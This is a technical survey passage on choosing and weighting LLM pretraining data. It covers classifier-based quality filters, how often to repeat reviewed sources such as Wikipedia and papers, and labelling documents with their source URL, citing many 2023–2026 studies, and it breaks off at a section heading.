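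*DataComp-LM* also contains two direct comparisons with signals about the source. In the first, a smaller model scored 26.1 when trained on the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how other pages link to a page. It scored 27.5 when trained on the same crawl without this selection, and 30.2 when trained on the pages the classifier selected.

In the second, the developers replaced a third of the crawl text with Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the core score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three crawls with weaker filtering, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for the crawl that the classifier had filtered. Several of the added sources had no formal review, so the loss can't be attributed to reviewed text in particular.

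### Educational value as scored by a language model

A developer can also describe good text in words and ask a language model to score pages against the description. For FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages chosen for their educational value, Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion a page met. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the developers told the model to focus on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific preprints, which are among the text closest to refereed science.

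Rating the whole crawl this way would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small model to predict Llama's ratings from a page's embedding. They kept the pages that it scored 3 or higher, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On 50,000 pages held back for checking, the small model's F1 score, which penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages, was 82%. The check treated Llama's ratings as correct, so the score measures only how well the small model matched Llama.

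In models of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, the filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the family of science questions that includes ARC-Easy. Models trained on the filtered text also did better on Wikipedia and academic writing, while those trained on the unfiltered text did better on social media and the general web. The filter increased the share of pages about education, history and politics. It reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel, so a developer who wants a model to know commercial law would have reason to object to it.

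In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much the score depends on presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. Across FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from failing to passing a cut-off of 3.

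Some of those pages may have deserved to pass, since a clear layout can make a page more educational. But the rewriting was meant to preserve their claims, so their higher scores are not evidence that they became more reliable. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could use such rewriting to get propaganda into training data.

They also asked students to rate 100 pages using the instructions Llama had received. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, so some of the error was already in the ratings the classifier learned from. The gap would probably be smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting.

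Both FineWeb-Edu and the DataComp-LM filter discard about 90% of their crawls, which leaves too little text for the longest training runs. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA combined several classifiers, relaxed some simpler filters and added rewritten text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best part of the resulting dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on the DataComp-LM selection. Because the team changed several things at once, the gain cannot be attributed to the combined classifiers alone.

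### Carrying the scores into other languages

Many languages have too little suitable text for their own reference set. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) used embeddings that place texts with similar meanings close together whatever their language, so a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic could score French pages. Models trained on the pages it selected averaged 41.5% on French tests, compared with 40.9% using a classifier trained on French and 39.5% without filtering. A different random sample of training examples could shift French results by 0.8 points, so the two classifiers are best regarded as tied.

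It is less clear what the Nordic classifier recognised in the French pages. Turki and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned the formatting of Wikipedia articles or instruction data, which looks similar in every language. Their reference texts also included multilingual versions of MMLU and regional exam questions from the INCLUDE test, and they evaluated the finished models on versions of both tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting pages that resemble the test questions.

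Replacing random web pages with harder bad examples improved the French-trained classifier. The new examples were pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative. This change raised the French average from 40.9% to 41.7%. The best share of pages to keep depended on the language. With a classifier trained on many languages, keeping 15% of French pages worked better than keeping 10%, while for Arabic, which had less text, keeping 56% worked better than repeating a smaller selection.

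In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used scores from existing English classifiers instead of separate reference sets. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. For 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, filtering with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average test score from 38.5% to 41.4%. They also took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and trained it on another 63 billion. It scored 53.4% with the best adapted classifier, compared with 52.9% with unfiltered text. The filter had less room to help because the new text was less than 1% of the model's training data.

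A filter that copies English standards might remove local knowledge. On a test of cultural knowledge, the larger model scored 61.6% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, 61.4% with a classifier trained on multilingual reference texts, and 59.3% with a version of the adapted classifier trained only on English pages. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation adds no cultural bias of its own, as long as the English classifier and the embeddings have none. That is a big assumption, because the method is meant to reproduce the English classifier's preferences in every other language.

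### The quality-filter experiment of 2023

Longpre and colleagues had already measured side effects of such filters. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, filtering or sources of the training text. For the quality experiment, they applied the classifier from PaLM and GLaM to a 2019 web crawl. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a particular task) and tested it on questions from several fields.

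| Pages kept | All questions | Biomedical | Academic | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | +6.4 | −2.2 |
| Best 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Best 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −3.5 |
| Best 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −6.7 |
| Worst 73% | −3.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

The figures are changes from a model trained on the whole crawl. The most useful comparison is between the best 73% and the worst 73% of pages, because the amount of text is the same. Training on the best pages gave an average score 4.3 points higher, so the classifier had picked out more useful pages. Dropping only the worst 9% gave the largest gain, which fits the later advice to use classifiers to remove noise. Scores on questions about books fell at every level of filtering, although the classifier was trained partly on books.

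The filtered models also produced more toxic text, according to an automatic detector of insults, threats and obscenity. In a second corpus, the books scored high for quality but contained an unusually large amount of profanity and sexual content. Such content in high-scoring text can't fully explain the result, because removing the highest-scoring pages from the crawl also increased toxic output. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score misses differences that matter to the finished model, and advise developers to use more than one.

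In the same corpus, Wikipedia got the highest quality scores, while academic papers and biomedical text from PubMed scored among the lowest. Much of that low-scoring text had been peer reviewed, but the classifier had learned from general prose, which differs from technical writing.

### What likeness can stand in for

A likeness score is a reasonable substitute for a person who throws out spam, broken text and empty pages. It can also select text that raises particular test scores, if the developer picks the reference set with those tests in mind. But it is a poor substitute for a record of review, because PubMed articles can score low and unreviewed forum answers can score high. The GPT-3 filter did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, and it favoured some social groups' writing.

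Using refereed articles as the reference set would not solve the problem. By the ratio derived above, the classifier would give higher scores to pages with features that are common in articles and rare on the web, such as abstracts, citations and technical terms, and a fabricated paper has all of these.

The score can still help identify accurate pages if they resemble the reference set more often than inaccurate ones do. Suppose a crawl holds 500 accurate and 500 inaccurate pages about a medicine, and the filter passes 60% of the accurate pages and 40% of the inaccurate ones. The selection then has 300 accurate and 200 inaccurate pages, so 60% of its pages are accurate, compared with 50% in the crawl. If the medicine's sellers rewrite the inaccurate pages in an encyclopedic style until 60% of them pass too, the accurate share of the selection falls back to 50%.

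Rewriting a page may change its likeness score, but it does not get the page reviewed by experts. A developer who has both likeness scores and review records can therefore use the scores to remove noise from pages of unknown origin, exempt documents with a verified review record from that filter, and base any extra weight on the review record.

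## Deciding how often to repeat reviewed sources

A developer who gives extra weight to reviewed text soon runs out of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model for which the Allen Institute for AI gathered 9.31 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 8.14 trillion of them, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks, a collection of open textbooks, together supplied 3.69 billion. The model then trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, so giving these two sources even 1% of that total would have meant using every page about 16 times.

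The repetition factor r is the number of times a model reads each unique token of a source:

$$r=\frac{h\,D}{U}$$

Here h is the source's mixture weight, D is the number of tokens in the whole run, and U is the number of unique tokens in the source. The first few passes usually help. After that, the model increasingly memorises the exact wording, and eventually its loss on unseen text of the same kind starts to rise (overfitting). Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and many developers use this as a rule of thumb. However, the researchers repeated the entire training set, whereas a developer who favours reviewed sources repeats only a small part of it.

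### Apple's 2,000 training runs

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in the Apple study *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested what happens when a training run repeats one scarce source and fills the rest with fresh web text. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce source was German, French or Swahili text; mathematical web pages; Wikipedia and scientific papers; or the highest-scoring pages of a web crawl. For each source, they varied the number of unique tokens and the mixture weight, and measured the loss on unseen text of the same kind.

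The best number of passes over the repeated text grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, far above the old limit of four. According to the researchers, the fresh text keeps the model from overfitting to the wording of the repeated text. The mixture weight was a poor guide to overfitting, because the same weight can mean two passes over a large source or fifty over a small one. With 50 million German tokens, for example, the best weight was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one of 539 million parameters. The larger model's run was about five times as long, so both weights come to roughly 20 passes.

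The runs with Wikipedia and scientific papers come closest to testing reviewed text, although neither source was limited to documents with a record of review. A model with 101 million parameters was trained on 30 billion tokens in total. About 30 passes worked best with 20 million unique tokens of Wikipedia and 100 million of papers, but the best number was below about 7 with 25 times as much of each. A developer doesn't need to find the exact number, since a wide range of numbers of passes did at least as well as the best mixture would have done with 10% less computation. Setting the number separately for each source helped, as a mixture with 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over the papers beat the best mixture that repeated both equally often.

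### How much a repeated token is worth

Sedova and colleagues convert repeated reading into an equivalent amount of fresh text from the same source, its effective data:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

The formula applies when r is at least 1. The decay constant r<sub>1</sub> sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When r is much smaller than r<sub>1</sub>, each pass counts almost in full. As r grows, the total approaches a ceiling of U(1 + r<sub>1</sub>).

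Suppose a developer has 5 billion tokens of reviewed text and plans a run of one trillion tokens. A weight of 5% means reading 50 billion reviewed tokens, or 10 passes. The researchers fit r<sub>1</sub> to each set of runs, so the value of 15 used here is only an illustration. With that value, the exponent is −9/15, or −0.6, and the bracket is 1 + 15 × (1 − 0.549), or about 7.8. Multiplying by 5 billion gives about 39 billion effective tokens.

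| Weight | Reviewed tokens read | Repetition factor | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 billion | 1 | 5 billion |
| 5% | 50 billion | 10 | 39 billion |
| 10% | 100 billion | 20 | 59 billion |
| 20% | 200 billion | 40 | 74 billion |

The ceiling is 80 billion effective tokens, however often the text is repeated. Raising the weight from 5% to 20% adds about 36 billion effective tokens and displaces 150 billion tokens of fresh web text. This helps only if a reviewed token is worth more than about four web tokens. The researchers' full law includes this relative value as another fitted parameter, along with a penalty that grows with the weight.

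The law is useful but rough. When fitted to the first half of training, it explained 80% of the weighted variation in loss in the second half for Wikipedia and the papers, compared with 72% for a version that counts every repeat as new text. In the experiments, following its recommended mixture wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture, while ignoring repetition wasted 88%. The researchers leave open whether their results extend to models with several billion parameters, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean that a model's statements are more accurate.

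### A wider selection or more repeats

A developer can also avoid repetition by accepting more documents. The Apple team tested this with pages ranked by the DataComp-LM quality classifier, using models of about 100 million parameters. The top 1% of pages held 26 million tokens, and the lower bands held more. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the next 9%. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 6% and nearly 10% for the correct next token.

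The comparison put the top 1% at a disadvantage because the lowest weight the team tried was 10%, which repeats its 26 million tokens about 115 times in a run of 30 billion tokens. A weight of 2% might have narrowed the gap considerably. When the researchers cut every selection to roughly the same size, the strictest one gave the lowest loss throughout. When they made the pools ten times larger, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles stayed ahead for the whole run. Higher-scoring pages were therefore better per token, but not by enough to offset about a hundred repetitions.

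The test text was the classifier's own reference set of instructions and forum explanations, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about reviewed documents, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A developer who would otherwise have to repeat Wikipedia's Featured Articles fifty times can make far fewer passes by adding the Good Articles, which outnumber them about five to one.

### Why other studies favour fewer repeats

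Three other studies mostly found that the best number of passes was below Apple's 15 to 20. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed web text with either 117 million tokens of Good and Featured articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to seven passes over Wikipedia, medical text, mathematics and code. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) gave the scarce source 80% of the mixture, so each extra pass also lengthened the run.

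| Study | Scarce source | Unique tokens as a share of the run | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | Wikipedia and papers | 0.4% | About 30 |
| Sedova and colleagues | Wikipedia and papers | 10% | Below 7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.17 billion parameters | Good and Featured articles | 3% | About 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia | 2.5% to 10% | 3 to 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Medical text | 2.5% to 10% | 3 to 4 |
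| Wang and Kanamori, 520 million parameters | PubMed | 10% | 8 |
| Wang and Kanamori, 520 million parameters | Court decisions | 7% | 12 |

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how much scarce text there was. Each extra pass over a source displaces a tenth of the mixture if the source's unique tokens make up 10% of the run, but only 0.4% of the mixture if they make up 0.4%. In a run as long as the Allen Institute's, Wikipedia's unique tokens are about 0.06% of the total, and the institute's collection of academic PDFs is about 16%. On this reasoning, a developer could repeat an encyclopedia far more often than a large library of papers. But the amount of scarce text can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues saw almost no change in the best number of passes when unique tokens made up between 2.5% and 10% of the run.

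Model size also affects the best number of passes, but the effect depends on the length of the run. When Zhou and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 3.7 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 24 at 30 million parameters to about 5 at 1.17 billion. When Li and colleagues lengthened the run in proportion to the model, as developers usually do, the best number rose slightly with size. They also found that models tolerate fewer repeats if the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, starts to fall early. The Apple runs held the rate constant after a short warm-up, but developers of large models normally lower it towards the end, so 15 to 20 passes may be too many for those models.

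Even within the safe range, a repeated token is worth less than a new one. When the total amount of training on Wikipedia was held fixed, two passes over half the articles gave only slightly worse results than one pass over all of them, but more than two passes over fewer articles gave much worse results. Four passes over mathematics text did little harm. A developer with money to spend on reviewed text may therefore do better to license or digitise more of it than to repeat the text it already has.

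A small trial run can mislead a developer about how often to repeat a reviewed source. Suppose the developer has 5 billion reviewed tokens and tests a 5% weight on a sixteenth of the planned trillion tokens. The trial reads 3.1 billion reviewed tokens, less than one pass, so it can't reveal any harm from the 10 passes in the full run. Cutting the reviewed source to a sixteenth as well restores the 10 passes. Zhou and colleagues found that the best mixture for their largest model was 85% web text, but a trial without this correction led to a mixture with no web text. The corrected trial came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. The correction failed for their smallest model, which had too few unique tokens left to learn from.

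Wang and Kanamori suggest carrying a shortlist of repeat counts forward from small models instead of a single count. They used models of 35 to 80 million parameters to pick three candidates each for PubMed and court decisions, and at 520 million parameters both shortlists contained the best of the seven counts tested. Reusing the single best count from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on court decisions.

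### Fitting the weights to results

This assumes that the developer has decided to favour reviewed text. Many researchers would instead give each source whatever weight produces the lowest loss or the best test scores, regardless of who checked it. This approach is reasonable, since a model may learn little from a refereed paper because it is too specialised, or may already predict such text well.

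*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known early methods of weighting sources. DoReMi, from 2023, trains a small model while raising the weight of the sources on which it lags furthest behind a reference model, then averages the weights over the run. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a formula that predicts loss from the weights, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This works if mixtures that are good for small models are also good for large ones.

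That assumption often fails. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the ranking of sources at a small scale reversed with ten times as much data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem by including model size in the formula. A mixture can transfer between models that are closer in size. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model.

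Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, include repetition in the fitted formula. They sort web pages into six bands by classifier score and add up the information that a model gains from each band:

$$I=\sum_{d} f_d\,M_d\,\log K\left(1-e^{-\lambda R_d/\log K}\right)$$

For band d, M<sub>d</sub> is the number of unique tokens used, R<sub>d</sub> the repetition factor, and f<sub>d</sub> the information per token. K is the total number of training tokens, and λ grows with the size of the model. The loss falls as a power of I. The researchers fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In the fitted formula, a token from one band carries about 40% as much information as a token from the band above. The formula predicted the loss of other runs, which used models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 425 billion tokens, with an average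 error of 0.15%.

They used it to search for the best mixture from a pool of 500 billion tokens. The top band held 5% of the pool, or 25 billion tokens, so the recommended weights imply these repetition factors:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Weight of the top band | Passes over the top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 20 |
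| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 16 |

As the run gets longer, the top band's weight falls more slowly than the run grows, so the number of passes rises. The figures for the longest runs are close to Apple's. They are predictions, but Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture found this way, and it beat the other mixtures they tried.

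A developer can combine the two approaches by grouping documents by their review records and estimating f for each group from training runs. If refereed papers then turned out to carry no more information per token than unrefereed papers on the same subjects, the loss would give no reason to favour them. Refereed papers might still have a real benefit that the loss does not capture, since a fitted weight reflects only what the chosen tests measure. Liu and colleagues computed their loss from five sets of test questions, mostly about science, general knowledge and common sense. The Allen Institute's fitted mixture changed when it switched its tests between question answering, mathematics and code. A developer who cares about the accuracy of drug doses, for example, has to include a test of it, or the fitted weights will not reflect it.

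### Encyclopedias, papers and books in recent open models

To set its source weights, the Allen Institute trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures and fitted a formula to predict test performance from the weights. It capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes. The resulting mixture gave an encyclopedia hardly any weight.

| Source | Unique tokens available | Tokens in the main training run | Share | Tokens used per token available |
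|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv preprints | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Computer code made up nearly all the rest. The web figure averages pages the developers dropped with pages they repeated up to seven times because a classifier scored them highly. They therefore used some unreviewed web pages seven times while leaving out about a third of Wikipedia. GPT-3's developers had instead repeated Wikipedia and left out much of the web crawl.

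The institute reasons that a small source can't do much in a run of trillions of tokens and is better kept for midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text that follows the main run. Midtraining also requires far less repetition to give a small source a large share. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the recipe for the previous generation, OLMo 2, in which a single pass over Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 7.1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. Supplying the same share of the newer model's main run would take about 114 passes. In OLMo 2's longest midtraining stage, of 300 billion tokens, four passes over the two sources supplied 4.9%.

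In the newer model's midtraining stage, Wikipedia appears only as synthetic questions and answers that another language model wrote from its articles. These make up 3% of the stage's 100 billion tokens. Questions made from Reddit discussions make up 5.9%, and academic PDFs make up 5%.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models also get most of their encyclopedic text late. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the first phase of training favours variety and the second favours sources that the developers rate highly, such as Wikipedia. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the switch comes after about 15 trillion of 20 trillion tokens, when the learning rate also begins to fall. Web text then drops from about 49% to 38% of the mixture, and the share of filtered PDFs rises. If Li and colleagues are right that models fit repeated text more closely at a low learning rate, the second phase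 is a good time to introduce reviewed text, but repeating it many times then is risky.

NVIDIA, too, turned Wikipedia into questions, which repeat the same facts in new wording. Adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score from 40.2 to 50.2 on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format.

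Not every developer concentrates academic papers at the end of training. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), their share falls from 16.7% in the first stage to 14.6%, 7.0% and finally 5.9%. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) starts from NVIDIA's published mixture and raises the academic share in the first and longest phase. Most mixtures no longer list books as a separate category. Nemotron 3 Nano's fifteen categories don't include one for books, though other collections may contain them.

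One developer's data choices can affect other developers' models. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's public releases, so NVIDIA's decisions about which pages and papers to include also shaped that model.

These recipes group documents by type and do not separate refereed papers from unrefereed ones. The Allen Institute's PDFs come from a crawl that started with academic sites, and the papers category in A.X K2 includes some patents and legal documents. A developer who wanted to favour only refereed work would have fewer unique tokens and need more passes over them for the same weight. If a fifth of the institute's PDF tokens had a verified review record, giving that fifth the full 13.6% share would take about four passes instead of less than one, and four is the most that Li and colleagues found useful for medical text.

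## Labelling the source instead of changing its weight

Giving reviewed text more weight means repeating it, dropping other text or scaling the loss. Metadata conditioning instead keeps every document at its ordinary weight and adds facts about it, usually its web address, to the text during training. Supporters hope that the model will learn how an encyclopedia differs from a forum, and perhaps which of the two is more reliable. There is much better evidence that models learn the difference than that they learn which source is more reliable.

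### How a label changes a prediction

Without a label, a model has to infer the source from the text so far. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simplified formula for this:

$$P(w\mid c)=\sum_{s} P(s\mid c)\,P(w\mid c,s)$$

Here w is the next token, c is the text before it, and s is the source. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 90% of the time in reference works and 40% of the time in forum posts. If the earlier text is equally likely to come from either source, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.65. If the earlier text is chatty enough to make a forum 80% likely, the probability falls to 0.5. A label that identifies the text as a reference work removes the uncertainty about the source and raises the probability to 0.9.

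According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), models trained without labels have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. A label comes from a record of where the document came from, so it can help where style is misleading. But the label does not indicate that reference works are right. A forum label would lower the model's probability for Canberra to 0.4, which would reduce the loss because forum posts often name another city there.

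### The MeCo procedure

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method they call MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". It works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line giving its domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model reads the label without training to predict it. In early trials, including the label in the loss slightly lowered test scores.
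3. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works without them.

The researchers trained models of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text and averaged their scores on ten tests, with five worked examples in each prompt. MeCo scored 56.7 and ordinary training 55.7. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data for the same score. The cooldown was necessary because a model that had labels throughout training scored only 50.3 when tested without them.

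Most of the gain came from two tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA gain would matter most to a developer who wants accurate models, but it did not hold at other model sizes.

| Parameters | Average, ordinary | Average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
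|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion (80 billion tokens) | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The average rose at every size, and also when Gao and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on two other web datasets. Each figure comes from a single run. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data and got averages between 55.5 and 55.7. Those runs shared their first 90%, so the variation between fully separate runs is probably larger.

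### Prompting with a chosen address

When a model has been trained with source labels, a user can put a web address before a question to influence the answer. In tests without worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It scored 60.9 with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. When given Wikipedia's address, the model was also several times less likely to produce toxic output than an ordinary model given no address.

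These results could mean that the model had learned which sites are reliable, or only that a trivia site's address signalled the right format, since such a site contains questions and answers, like the test. The researchers also made up an address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and the average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The model can't have learned during training how reliable an invented site was, so it must have responded to the words in the name. For TruthfulQA they invented factcheckfun.com, which raised the MeCo model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so the improvement on that test didn't depend on training with labels.

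Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, shared by all pages from that site, and the average stayed at 56.7. The benefit therefore didn't depend on the meaning of a name such as "wikipedia", although the model could still have learned which strings marked pages worth learning from. Labels that a language model generated from each page's text, such as "technology leader biography", produced an average of 56.6. These labels described only the topic, so the benefit doesn't require information about who published a page. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups of documents, or may just organise what it learns better without distinguishing good documents from bad ones.

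### Which labels help

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared more kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, and left 10% of the text unlabelled throughout training. The scores are averages over nine tests.

| Label before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
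| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Fine quality score (two digits, such as 37) | 47.3 |
| Coarse quality score (3, 4 or 5) | 46.6 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 |
| The same five meaningless tokens for every document | 47.1 |

The model with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's final score. Detailed labels helped and coarse ones did not, so labelling documents only as "reviewed" or "unreviewed" may not help. However, the quality score was calculated from the text, while a review record can add information that the text lacks.

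The five meaningless tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information about its source. Adding them still produced a 0.4-point gain, compared with 1.0 points from addresses. The researchers found that the model used these tokens differently in high-quality documents than in others, so it had apparently picked up signs of quality from the text alone. The differences in the table are small. The researchers averaged three runs for each kind of label that beat ordinary training, but do not report doing so for ordinary training.

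The benefits of the labels did not add up when the labels were combined. A model trained with both addresses and fine quality scores learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as the model trained without labels. In an earlier study with the same set-up, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that combining addresses with coarse quality scores reduced the average to 46.1. They suggest that the two labels may group the documents in conflicting ways. A developer who already uses addresses therefore needs to test whether adding a review label helps.

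*Beyond URLs* also separates the parts of a URL. In "https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata", "https://" is the same for almost every page, the domain ("en.wikipedia.org") identifies the site, and the path ("/wiki/Metadata") often names the topic.

| Part used as the label | Average score |
|---|---|
| "https://" | 46.6 |
| Domain | 47.2 |
| Path | 46.9 |
| Full address | 47.7 |

When the model read a full address, most of its attention (the weight it gives earlier tokens when making a prediction) went to "https://", which did not improve the scores. The path alone reduced the training loss almost as fast as the full address, but the score rose by only 0.2 points. The researchers attribute the drop in loss to copying, because the path often contains words that appear in the text. This makes the text easier to predict without necessarily teaching the model much.

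The domain alone raised the score by 0.5 points, half the gain from the full address. Of the parts of the address, the domain comes closest to identifying the source, but it often reveals the subject as well. Physicsforums.com and gamefaqs.com are both among the 50 most common domains in Gao and colleagues' training data, and a model can use either name to predict a document's vocabulary. In news, a domain can also reveal the country. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of labels for news from different places, found a modest but consistent benefit and attributed much of it to country codes, regional domains and the identity of the outlet.

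When the label follows the text, the model has to predict it. In this position, coarse quality scores raised the average to 47.1, while fine scores and addresses reached only 46.8. The model predicted the fine scores very accurately, and the researchers suspect that it specialised in this task at the expense of others.

Training with address labels did make document quality somewhat easier to detect in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality score from this activity, and the classifiers were more accurate for models trained with addresses than for the unlabelled model. But the score measures educational value rather than accuracy, so the result shows only that the models trained with addresses were better at recognising textbook-like pages.

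### When labels fail or do harm

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that training with web addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8 and the one trained without them scored 46.7. With no examples, they scored 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no gain, with scores of 46.7 with five examples and 46.2 with none. They used different data, models and testing software from Gao and colleagues, so this suggests that the benefit depends on the set-up, but doesn't refute the original result.

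*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* offers an explanation based on experiments with artificial languages. The researchers defined 32 grammars through five two-way choices between sets of rules. They labelled half of the training sentences with some or all of these choices and left the rest unlabelled. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

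| Tokens given | No labels in training | Labels for three choices | Labels for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

After only five tokens, the models with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance. Labels that often give the answer reduce the need to infer it from a few tokens. After longer openings, the model with three labels did slightly better than the unlabelled one.

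This could be a serious drawback because real questions are often short. Someone who types "Is this mushroom safe?" gives few clues about what kind of document should follow. The collapse to 0% is probably specific to the artificial task, since real models trained with addresses did about as well as ordinary ones on short prompts. A developer can also supply a suitable label whenever the model is used, which substantially lowered the loss in the artificial languages.

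In 2025, *The SMeL Test* described models trained on labelled text as small proofs of concept, but at least one large developer has since adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters per token. Its developers labelled every training text with its type, language, domain and source. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they included the labels in the loss at first and excluded them later, assuming the model had by then learned to use them.

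### Junk text and the storage of facts

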